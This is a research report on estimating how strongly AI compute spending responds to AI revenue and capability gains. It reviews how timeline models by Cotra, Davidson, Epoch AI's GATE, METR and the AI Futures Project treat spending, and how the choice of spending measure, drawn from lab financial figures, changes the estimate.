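# Estimating how strongly AI investment responds to capability gains and revenue

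## The spending loop and the number to be estimated

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies' spending on computing power has grown several-fold a year. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *The finances of AI*, a set of summaries by the research organisation Epoch AI. More computing power has been one of the main reasons AI systems have improved, so anyone who forecasts when AI will transform the economy has to assume something about future spending. Some forecasters fix its path in advance. Others let spending rise as the systems improve and earn money, so they need to estimate how strongly it rises. This number, the spending response, is the percentage change in AI spending caused by a one percent change in AI revenue or by a one-point gain on some scale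 of AI capability.

Such a number is needed because AI spending forms a loop. An AI lab, meaning a company that develops leading AI models, pays for chips and data centres, most of which it rents. It uses part of this compute for research and training to produce better models, and part to run the models for more customers. Better models bring in revenue. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rise to demand for its newer models and its products for businesses. The revenue pays for more compute. Revenue and visible progress also persuade shareholders and lenders to provide money beyond what the lab earns.

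The labs describe their business similarly. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, calls it a "flywheel" that runs from compute to research to products to revenue and back to compute. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, use the term "compute feedback loop". Economists have included versions of this loop in formal growth models. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, higher output finances further research, and growth becomes explosive if this loop and a technological feedback loop together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the loop can describe a whole economy, where output is GDP, or a single AI firm,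 where output is revenue. They call the effects within the firm "self-evidently already occurring", though the strength of those effects is harder to determine.

### Exogenous and endogenous spending

Suppose a forecaster assumes that AI spending will double every year until 2030. The assumption may be based on a careful reading of the past trend, but the forecast will show the same spending whether AI revenue booms or collapses. Such spending is exogenous, meaning that the modeller sets it from outside the model.

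Suppose instead the forecaster assumes that labs and their backers each year spend twice what AI earned the year before. Spending is then endogenous, because the 2029 figure depends on 2028 revenue, which depends on how good the 2028 models are, which depends on earlier spending. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a realistic version. It argues that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will invest, release products, see what the products earn and then reconsider. *GATE* (2025), a full economic model, starts with compute investment at a default of $200 billion a year and calculates the later path, with extra costs that rise steeply when investment is high relative to the existing stock of compute.

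Whether spending is treated as exogenous or endogenous matters most when events depart from the trend. A year of disappointing revenue doesn't change the compute forecast if spending is exogenous. If spending is endogenous, that year lowers the next year's compute and, through it, the quality of later models, while a good year raises both. The size of the spending response determines how much these early surprises affect later years.

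### Two forms of the response

The first form, written ε, is the percentage by which a one percent increase in revenue raises spending. Economists call such a number an elasticity, and Cunningham and colleagues define it with every other input held constant. If ε is constant, spending is proportional to revenue raised to the power ε, so ε is also the slope of log spending with respect to log revenue.

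If AI revenue triples in a year, spending also triples if ε = 1, but rises by a factor of 3 to the power 0.3, or about 1.4, if ε = 0.3. After three such years, revenue is 27 times its starting level, and spending that began at $100 billion a year reaches $2.7 trillion if ε = 1 and about $270 billion if ε = 0.3. A forecaster who cannot tell whether ε is 0.3 or 1 is therefore unsure of the spending level by a factor of ten within three years, even with perfect knowledge of revenue.

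The value of ε also determines how spending changes as a share of revenue. At ε = 1 the share stays constant. Below 1 it falls as the industry grows. For example, if a lab spends two dollars for every dollar it earns and its revenue then triples, with ε = 0.3 it ends up spending about 93 cents per dollar earned. Above 1 the share rises, and outsiders have to cover a growing part of the spending. This is possible for a while, for instance if each jump in revenue convinces investors that much larger jumps will follow.

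The second form, β, relates spending to capability directly. It is the change in log spending caused by a one-point gain on a capability scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score. If β = 0.05, a one-point gain raises spending by about 5 percent and a ten-point gain raises it by about 65 percent. Unlike ε, β depends on the units of the scale, so a value for one index does not carry over to another.

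A capability gain can raise spending by increasing revenue or by impressing investors before any customer has paid. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists revenue, customers' commitments and progress in model capability among the evidence on which the company bases its investment decisions. β includes both routes. Suppose a point of capability adds 10 percent to revenue and ε is 0.3. The revenue route then contributes about 0.03 to β, and if β is 0.05, the remaining 0.02 is a reaction to the progress itself. A model that included both ε and the whole of β would count the revenue route twice.

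The word "caused" matters in both definitions. ε measures how strongly spending would respond if revenue were higher and nothing else had changed. Dividing last year's growth in spending by last year's growth in revenue does not give ε, because spending also raises revenue.

### The loop in two equations

The effect that runs the other way is the return effect, φ: the percentage change in AI revenue caused by a one percent change in AI spending, by way of better or more widely served models. With both effects in place, the loop takes two lines:

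s = εr + u

r = φs + v

Here s is the natural logarithm of annual AI spending and r is the natural logarithm of annual AI revenue. The term u stands for every other cause of spending, such as interest rates, rivalry between firms, government policy, or excitement over a demonstration that has not yet earned any revenue. The term v stands for every other cause of revenue.

Research ideas that improve models without extra compute belong in v, as do price changes and the spread of existing models to new customers. You and Bye judge that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while from new customers even if models stopped improving. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's filing that price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters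 of 2026.

These equations have no separate symbol for capability. Improvements that result from spending act through φ, those that occur without it act through v, and investors' direct reaction to progress is part of u.

Substituting each equation into the other gives the level at which the two quantities settle:

s = (u + εv) / (1 − εφ)

r = (v + φu) / (1 − εφ)

The product εφ measures the strength of the loop. Suppose, purely for illustration, that φ = 0.5 and a popular new product raises revenue by 10 percent at unchanged spending. If ε = 1, spending rises by 10 percent, which raises revenue by another 5 percent, which raises spending by another 5 percent, and so on in shrinking steps until revenue is about 20 percent above where it began. If ε = 0.3, the first round adds 3 percent to spending and 1.5 percent to revenue, and revenue ends up a little under 12 percent higher. If εφ reached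 one, the steps would stop shrinking, and spending and revenue would keep raising each other without any further outside boost until a shortage of power, chips or capital weakened one of the two effects.

Cunningham and colleagues also multiply elasticities around a loop, but in a larger model with several loops. They assume that compute accumulates one-for-one with output, which amounts to ε = 1 in this report's notation, rather than estimating the link. They leave the economic loops out of their numerical exercise for simplicity and because they expect these loops to be slower than the one in which AI speeds up AI research.

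OpenAI's own figures illustrate how hard it is to do better. Friar reports that the company's compute grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts between 2023 and 2025 while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, and concludes that compute determined how many customers OpenAI could serve. If so, φ is close to one (with gigawatts standing in for dollars). But Friar also writes that revenue funds the next round of compute, and attributing the whole pattern to that link would give an ε close to one from the same figures.

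The equations also leave out time. OpenAI notes that infrastructure must be planned years ahead, while models and demand change much faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which describes this compute as significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts. A lab can therefore respond to a surge in demand within months by paying more, and respond more fully over years, so an ε estimated from quarterly data may not suit a ten-year forecast.

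### Who spends, and in response to what

At least three groups make the decisions about AI spending, and they consider different factors, though we have so far treated that spending as a single quantity with a single response.

The labs spend their revenue and the capital they raise. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter when its revenue was $10 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, so its operating costs were about twice its revenue. Anthropic came much closer to covering its costs, with operating expenses of $17.5 billion against $17.0 billion of revenue, but it also raised capital. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed a sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, together with a private placement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives the combined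 proceeds. The amount raised does not show why investors supplied it, but the first equation depends on the reason. Capital supplied because revenue has risen is part of the response to revenue and belongs in ε, while capital supplied because interest rates have fallen belongs in u.

Labs also commit to spending far more than they now earn. Rijo puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue, although the payments are spread over many years. Commitments this large depend on the revenue the company expects, and current revenue matters largely as evidence about it.

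The hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres (here Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle), build ahead of demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital expenditure for 2026 (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) at nearly $700 billion, part of it for future capacity. They can build early because their large older businesses in advertising, retail and software help fund it. But this funding is limited. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the group's capital expenditure was on track to exceed its operating cash flow in the third quarter.

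Companies that build ahead of demand can still fall behind it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, grows about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold. Most AI compute probably goes to uses outside the frontier labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so hyperscalers' capital expenditure can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

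Outside investors fund both groups, sometimes before revenue grows. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) was below $9 billion. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion of debt for the programme, much of it before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026. Google and the chip company Broadcom, which both profit when Anthropic deploys more of the chips they supply, promised to absorb part of any losses on most of this debt. The lenders were responding more to revenue forecasts and the two suppliers' credit than to revenue itself.

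There may therefore be several spending responses to estimate, one for each group and perhaps one for each time horizon. Adding the groups' spending together could count the same machines twice, because their accounts overlap. When Anthropic pays Google for cloud services, the payment is compute spending for Anthropic and revenue for Google, but Google may already have counted the machines as capital expenditure. The right number to use depends on the forecast. The size of the largest training runs depends mainly on what the labs can pay for, while the world's total stock of AI chips depends much more on the hyperscalers and their lenders.

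## How timeline models set the response

Several well-known forecasts of transformative AI treat spending or compute as exogenous, which sets the spending response to zero. In Tom Davidson's model, spending speeds up once, when AI can do a certain share of human work. In Epoch AI's *GATE*, spending adjusts continuously to AI's future value. None of these modellers estimated the response from how AI spending had reacted to AI revenue.

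### Spending on a fixed schedule

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. To estimate when a developer could afford that much, she multiplied three quantities that grow over time: the dollars a developer spends on the largest training run, the computation each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms.

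Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which builds on Cotra's work, describes her spending forecast. Her best guess is that spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1 percent of US GDP, then grows by 3 percent a year. Davidson expects the largest run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion, in line with Cotra's projections, which implies about $1 billion in 2025, two doublings earlier. He equates her 1 percent threshold with 0.25 percent of world output, or a little over $200 billion at the $85 trillion he uses for world output. On this schedule, spending reaches that level in the mid-2040s.

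Davidson calculates that spending, hardware and algorithms each grow at about 28 percent a year in Cotra's projection, so the effective size of the largest run grows at about 84 percent. (These are continuous growth rates, which can be added together. A continuous rate of 28 percent is about 32 percent over a full year.) Once spending hits the cap, the growth rate of effective size falls to about 59 percent. A ten-thousandfold increase in effective size takes 11 years at the first rate and 15 at the second. But the spending schedule doesn't depend on AI's revenue or capabilities, so ε and β are both zero.

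Later forecasters have often kept the fixed path but based it on different evidence. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* combines projections of training investment, algorithmic progress, and the availability and cost of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes OpenAI's compute spending from 2018 to 2025 and extends it with the company's own forecasts. Those forecasts presumably depend on what OpenAI expects to earn, so they include some response to revenue. But that response rests on OpenAI's assumptions, and a model that takes the forecasts as given can't show how spending would change if revenue fell short of expectations.

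A particularly plain example is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Thomas Kwa built the model to be easier to understand than existing ones with dozens of parameters. It assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029, and that the yearly growth factor then falls linearly from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. If computation per dollar keeps improving at about 28 percent a year, roughly the rate Davidson reports for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, spending on compute about doubles each year until 2029.

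Kwa draws the parameters for automation and research productivity from ranges and runs the model many times to see how much each one changes the forecast. He uses only one path for compute, so these runs can't show how much the forecast date depends on spending. METR acknowledges that, unlike GATE, the model leaves out effects on the wider economy that feed back into AI progress. Kwa thinks the compute path matters. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall", and he counts a slowdown in compute growth around 2030 as part of that wall.

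The *AI Futures Model* (2025), the rival model that Kwa set out to simplify, treats compute the same way. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The modellers prepare series of numbers beforehand for the leading developer's compute and human workforce, and use both as inputs. They think growth in these inputs may slow as developers reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, so a judgement about investors does affect the forecast, but only through the prepared series. When the group revised its model in December 2025, it projected slower growth in both inputs than before, and this change alone delayed its forecast of a superhuman AI coder by about a year.

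*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) adds ways to judge how capable an AI must be to replace a company's programmers, including one based on revenue. This method relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead extrapolate this relation and guess how much revenue a company would have when its AI could take over all coding. Their model thus links capability to revenue, but does not link revenue to the compute a company can buy. Halstead notes in the update that the input series had not changed since December, although Halstead's own expectations for AI capital expenditure had risen. If spending were endogenous, the year's extra revenue would have raised the compute path automatically.

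The part of β that runs through revenue would be easy to calculate if ε were known. If revenue grows tenfold over 15 points, each point adds about 0.15 to its natural logarithm. Multiplying by ε gives the revenue part of β, which is about 0.05 if ε = 0.3 and 0.15 if ε = 1. The AI Futures Project puts current progress at about 15 points a year, so a year of progress would double spending if ε = 0.3 and multiply it by ten if ε = 1. Both figures assume that the fitted relation holds, and the group warns that revenue has other drivers, including profit margins and the share of a company's compute used to serve customers. For the near future, the group uses revenue growth of five- to sevenfold a year.

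The group's latest timelines are much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) keep the existing model and its parameter distributions, and select the simulated runs that agree with METR's recent estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If they are right, the spending response has little effect on that date, since developers must already have planned or built most of the compute they will use in 2027. The response would matter much more if such AI arrived several years later.

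A fixed compute path can still reflect how investors respond to results, because the recent trend already contains whatever feedback was at work while it formed. Extrapolating the trend assumes that this feedback will continue at about the same rate. Adding a response to a model like Kwa's by applying ε to all future revenue growth would count the same feedback twice, because past revenue helped produce the compute trend. It is safer to apply ε only to revenue surprises. If revenue in some year is 10 percent below the level that the trend presupposes, spending falls below its path by roughly ε times 10 percent.

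### A threshold that changes the growth rate

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can do a fifth of human cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. The model joins Cotra's framework to a model of the economy. In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, AI gradually takes over tasks in ordinary production and in hardware and software research, and part of the resulting output goes back into capital, compute and research. Spending on AI grows at one rate before an event he calls "wake-up" and at a faster rate afterwards.

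In the model's standard settings, wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI, and could do it within a year if they made it a priority. By his rule of thumb, 1 percent of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year, so AI at the threshold could do work worth about $3 trillion a year.

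Davidson's case for such an event starts from his belief that AI systems well short of human level could add tens or even hundreds of trillions of dollars a year to world output. When he wrote, AI investment was in the tens of billions. He infers that governments, technology companies and investors knew AI was important but greatly underrated it. He thinks they will probably realise this when impressive demonstrations make AI's potential obvious, and at the latest when AI actually produces such sums. He then expects them to raise investment as fast as they can until it reaches trillions of dollars a year.

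How fast that is depends, in Davidson's view, on chip factories more than on anyone's willingness to pay. The growth rate he chooses for the world's total spending on AI compute is therefore an estimate of how quickly industry could produce more chips in an all-out effort, and he ignores the higher prices that such demand would bring. He gets the number from three comparisons, to which he gives about equal weight:

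| Comparison | Growth rate observed | Range Davidson takes from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue of TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Doubling chip factories in the time it takes to build one | 14–35% | 10–25% |

The average of the three midpoints is about 22 percent a year. Davidson says he would be surprised by less than 10 percent or more than 40. He also looked at total semiconductor industry revenue, which grew at 6 to 18 percent, but found it less informative because weak demand had held it back.

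The largest training run can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Davidson thinks one run could use at most about 10 percent of the world's computation in a year. He estimates that this leaves room for the share to rise by a factor of between ten and a thousand when the fast period starts, and he has it rise at about 75 percent a year. Adding the 22 percent gives the headline figure in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which has spending on the largest run growing at about 97 percent after wake-up, or 2.6-fold over a full year. Growth falls to 22 percent once the share can rise no further. The 75 percent is uncertain. Another passage in the same section gives 110 percent, and Davidson finds anything from 55 to 450 percent conceivable.

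Research spending also grows faster after wake-up, though the change is smaller. Davidson assumes that spending on hardware research grows 17 percent a year, up from a recent 4 or 5 percent. His comparisons include American defence research after the Second World War, which grew 15 percent a year, and research at the chip designer Nvidia, which grew 19 percent a year between 2016 and 2021. For software research, he raises the growth rate from 20 to 25 percent. He describes all these numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

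Davidson caps spending on AI compute at 10 percent of world output, or about $10 trillion a year when he wrote. He starts from the roughly 60 percent of GDP that goes to wages, reasoning that the world might pay a comparable share to rent chips that do the work of human brains. He cuts this to 10 percent to allow for the other costs of running AI and for the chance that AI will earn less than the people it replaces. In most runs of his model, AI can do all cognitive tasks before spending reaches the cap.

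This treatment works like a switch, so a single ε or β describes it badly. An advance that takes automation from 3 percent to 5 percent does not change spending. The next advance, from 5 percent to 7 percent, sets off growth that makes the largest run 18 times as expensive within three years. After that, the growth rate no longer depends on results, and a collapse in AI revenue the following year would not slow it. Real investors probably adjust spending more gradually, both up and down. Davidson has the opposite worry, that letting only the growth rate change is too cautious, because spending might also jump to a higher level as soon as investors wake up.

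Davidson concedes that there is no straightforward way to measure the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. So nobody can say with confidence whether the world has passed 6 percent, and a forecaster can't check the threshold against how spending changed when the world reached it. Actual investors must be reacting to things they can see, such as revenue, customers' orders and demonstrations.

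Davidson does not model firms' incentives to invest in AI research and large training runs, which he considers a significant weakness. His model assumes that investment rises after wake-up, whether or not it would be profitable. He notes that this assumption could fail if AI firms struggle to capture the value they create, because they might then be unable to raise money for training runs much above, say, $5 billion, even after many important people have woken up. In that case ε, or at least the return to investors, would be low, and the model does not include this possibility.

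The record so far suggests that the model's original parameters made progress too slow. According to the AI Futures Project, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040 with the parameters Davidson chose. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updating the model for this moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### A planner who looks ahead

Davidson suggested one remedy, a model in which investment decisions aim to maximise future profits, and noted that Epoch AI was working on something similar. That work became *GATE*, in which a social planner makes the investment decisions. A social planner is an imaginary decision-maker who controls all saving and investment in the economy. The planner in *GATE* divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI compute, and research on hardware and software. It aims to maximise the total value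 of people's present and future consumption rather than profit, with future consumption counting for less. In the default version, the planner also knows exactly how AI will develop. Epoch used a social planner to avoid making arbitrary assumptions about how firms compete in AI markets.

Investment in this model responds to everything that affects the future value of AI. More compute lets AI automate more tasks and run more "digital workers" on each of them. This raises output, which leaves more to invest, and it also raises the payoff from further automation. Adjustment costs, the extra costs of investing quickly, are the main restraint on investment.

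That restraint is weak. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner in the default run would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. This is about 24 percent of world output, and 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour, and AI could take over much of that work under full automation, so bringing full automation forward by one year might be worth tens of trillions of dollars. The planner is certain of this gain and can direct a quarter of the world's output without a lender's approval, so it invests despite the adjustment costs.

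In the same run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Growth takes off well before AI can do everything because AI labour, unlike human labour, can multiply as fast as someone pays for the chips. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and it reaches 30 percent once AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, called such predictions far too aggressive to be plausible and thought 23 percent in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI also tells users that the model's outputs are not the organisation's own forecasts. They depend on the assumptions the user enters, and the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

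The team then looked for forces that would tame the results, and wrote three optional additions. Two of them bear on investment.

One addition covers the benefits of research that the investor doesn't capture. When a lab finds a better training method, competitors soon learn of it and customers keep part of the gain. The addition makes the planner undervalue research accordingly. Potlogea and Ho found that it barely changes the investment figure for 2025, probably because it discounts the returns to research but not those to chips and data centres, which still bring full automation closer.

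Doubt about how much AI can automate has a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho ran a version in which the planner sees a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it can eventually automate all of them. This doubt and the research discount together reduce first-year investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still around $15 trillion and far more than anyone was spending.

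The uncertainty addition is also the part of GATE that comes closest to making investment respond to capability. The planner updates its beliefs on the evidence, so if AI passed 30 percent automation in that example, the planner would rule out the more pessimistic possibility and have reason to invest more. This response depends on what the evidence implies about the future, so it can be large even if the new systems have earned nothing yet. Davidson's wake-up is a cruder version of the same idea.

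The third addition stops people who lose their work to AI from moving to other tasks, which makes the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck. With all three additions, the economy still grows 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho say they don't know why actual investment is so far below the planner's. Investors may expect regulation or punitive taxes on large profits, doubt that robots will do physical work cheaply, or simply copy one another and assume the future will resemble the past. GATE might also be wrong in ways that investors can see. On balance, Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but it could as easily be evidence against the model. Whether one can infer investors' beliefs from investment is a separate problem. Because GATE overshoots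 first-year spending by so much, it isn't a good source for the size of the response, even if its mechanism is sensible.

In an outside review obtained by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praises the model and recommends publication, but several of his criticisms concern investment. He calls the planner a reasonable place to start. If markets were sufficiently complete, competitive firms would make the same choices as the planner, apart from the spillovers of research. Actual markets depart from this, and Golub thinks it very important to include wedges, which are taxes, subsidies or anything else that makes real investors' incentives differ from the planner's. Because investment builds on earlier investment, even modest wedges could shift timelines a lot.

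These gaps need not all reduce spending. Golub notes that in a nearly winner-take-all market, firms may overinvest early to strengthen their claim on later monopoly profits. Two labs that each fear coming second could together spend more than a planner would want. Golub also disputes that the world obviously does too little AI research, since the firms doing it also ignore the risks they impose on others. Finally, Golub asks for a better justification of the adjustment costs, which are the main thing that keeps the planner from building even faster.

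Another reason GATE cannot supply a value of ε is that its planner gives no special importance to this year's AI revenue, because it owns the whole economy and cares about the worth of AI over the coming decades. A lab that misses its sales target may have to cut its next order of chips, because it needs the cash and because lenders and shareholders judge it by its sales. The planner faces neither pressure, so it would carry on almost as before if sales fell short for reasons unrelated to future automation. Investment in GATE therefore responds very strongly to expectations and only weakly to current revenue. Real AI companies probably respond less to expectations and more to revenue than the planner does.

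### How the response multiplies a push to spending

These choices would matter less if the response changed forecasts by only a few percent. The two equations of the loop show when it does more. Imagine a lasting outside push to spending, such as a subsidy for data centres, a permanent fall in interest rates or, in the other direction, a tax on chips. It changes u in the spending equation, and the loop multiplies its final effect on log spending by

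1 / (1 − εφ).

The table uses an illustrative φ of 0.8. The last column shows the effect of a measure that would have cut spending by 10 percent if nobody had reacted to the lost revenue.

| ε | εφ | Multiplier | A lasting 10 percent cut becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 percent |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 13 percent |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 18 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 3.6 | 31 percent |
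| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 41 percent |
| 1.1 | 0.88 | 8.3 | 58 percent |
| 1.25 or more | 1 or more | no settled level | runaway change |

With a fixed path, as in the models of Cotra, METR and the AI Futures Project, the multiplier is 1, which affects their predictions about policy. The AI Futures Project changed its model in August 2026 partly to predict the effects of measures that would reduce the compute available for AI development. Without a link from revenue back to compute, a model counts only the compute that the measure itself removes. The error would be small if ε were 0.3, but if ε were 1, the eventual loss would be about four times the amount removed directly.

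A forecaster also needs to know ε more precisely the higher it is. Mistaking 0.3 for 0.4 changes the multiplier from 1.3 to 1.5, which hardly matters next to the other uncertainties in a timeline model, but mistaking 1 for 1.1 changes it from 5 to 8.3. The return effect φ, which measures how much revenue extra spending brings in, matters just as much because only the product of ε and φ enters the formula. Even an excellent estimate of ε is therefore of limited use without some idea of φ. With ε = 1, lowering φ from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the multiplier from 5 to 1.7.

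The formula gives the level at which spending settles, but spending takes a long time to reach that level when the loop is strong. If each trip round the loop takes a year, then with ε = 0.3 a 1 percent push has grown to 1.24 percent after one year and 1.30 percent after two, which is nearly the whole effect. With ε = 1 it has grown to 1.8 percent after one year and 2.95 percent after three, against a final value of 5 percent. A forecast that ends in 2030 would therefore include only part of the difference between a weak and a strong response, while one that runs to 2045 would include nearly all of it.

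If ε were 1.5 and φ stayed at 0.8, εφ would exceed 1, and a 1 percent push would lead to a further rise of 1.2 percent, then 1.44 percent, and so on. A modeller who allows feedback this strong has to limit spending in some other way. Davidson uses the growth rate of chip production and a ceiling of 10 percent of world output, while GATE uses adjustment costs. When εφ exceeds 1, these limits largely determine how high spending goes and how fast, and the exact value of ε mainly affects how soon they take effect.

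## Measures of AI spending and of capability

Any estimate of the spending response depends on what counts as AI spending. The term has at least four meanings: the cost of the largest training run, a lab's total compute spending, hyperscalers' capital expenditure, and the future payments that companies have contracted to make. These measures grow at very different rates. Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled every year since 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports from company filings that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose by 69 percent in 2025. The paper also shows that Microsoft's signed leases on data centres it had not yet occupied more than doubled in the nine months to March 2026. Comparing each of these measures with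 the same revenue figures would give very different values of ε.

### The largest training run

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts concern the largest training run, the biggest single computation that produces a finished model. Labs generally keep its size secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders estimate a run's cost by multiplying the estimated number of arithmetic operations by a price per operation.

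In December 2026 Anthropic provided a rare check on public estimates of training computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the estimates for Claude had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point that day and added that some models took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

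A run of that size is cheap by the industry's current standards. Suppose an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion more in the third quarter. One such run would cost less than 1 percent of the nine-month total and about a seventh of the $1 billion that Cotra's schedule implies for the largest run of 2025.

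But Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, while the older forecasts are about the largest ones. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's biggest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The correction therefore lowers many points in a series of training costs but may not change the highest ones.

Errors in outsiders' estimates distort the growth rate of such a series only if their proportional size changes over time. If outsiders had always overestimated by a factor of two, the series would have the wrong level but the right growth rate, and an elasticity calculated from it would be unaffected. If they had gone from accurate estimates to threefold overestimates within two years, apparent growth of fourfold a year would really have been about 2.3-fold a year. The estimates can also be circular,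 because outsiders with little other evidence may infer the size of a training run from the lab's known hardware or budget. The training-cost series then partly copies the compute-spending series.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms rather than bigger training runs. But finding those algorithms also takes compute, because researchers test ideas by training many smaller models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The cost of the largest run excludes that work, so it is a poor measure of what a lab invests in better models.

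### What labs pay for compute

A lab's total compute spending covers experiments, training and serving customers. Anthropic's rose about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annualised rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. Its cloud bill for 2025 was on course to exceed $15 billion, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026.

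Before Anthropic filed to go public, outsiders had to estimate its finances from leaks. Epoch AI used reports in The Information that the company expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The same reports gave $4.1 billion as the cost of training models and 40 percent as the gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Those direct costs were therefore 60 percent of $4.5 billion, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI counts all of this as compute for running models, which is probably slightly too high because direct costs can also include items such as customer support. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative".

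Two Chinese labs, Minimax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Together with the Anthropic estimate, they show how differently labs divide their compute:

| Lab | Period | Research and training | Serving customers | Share for research and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Minimax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
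| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025, after giving a larger share to research the year before.

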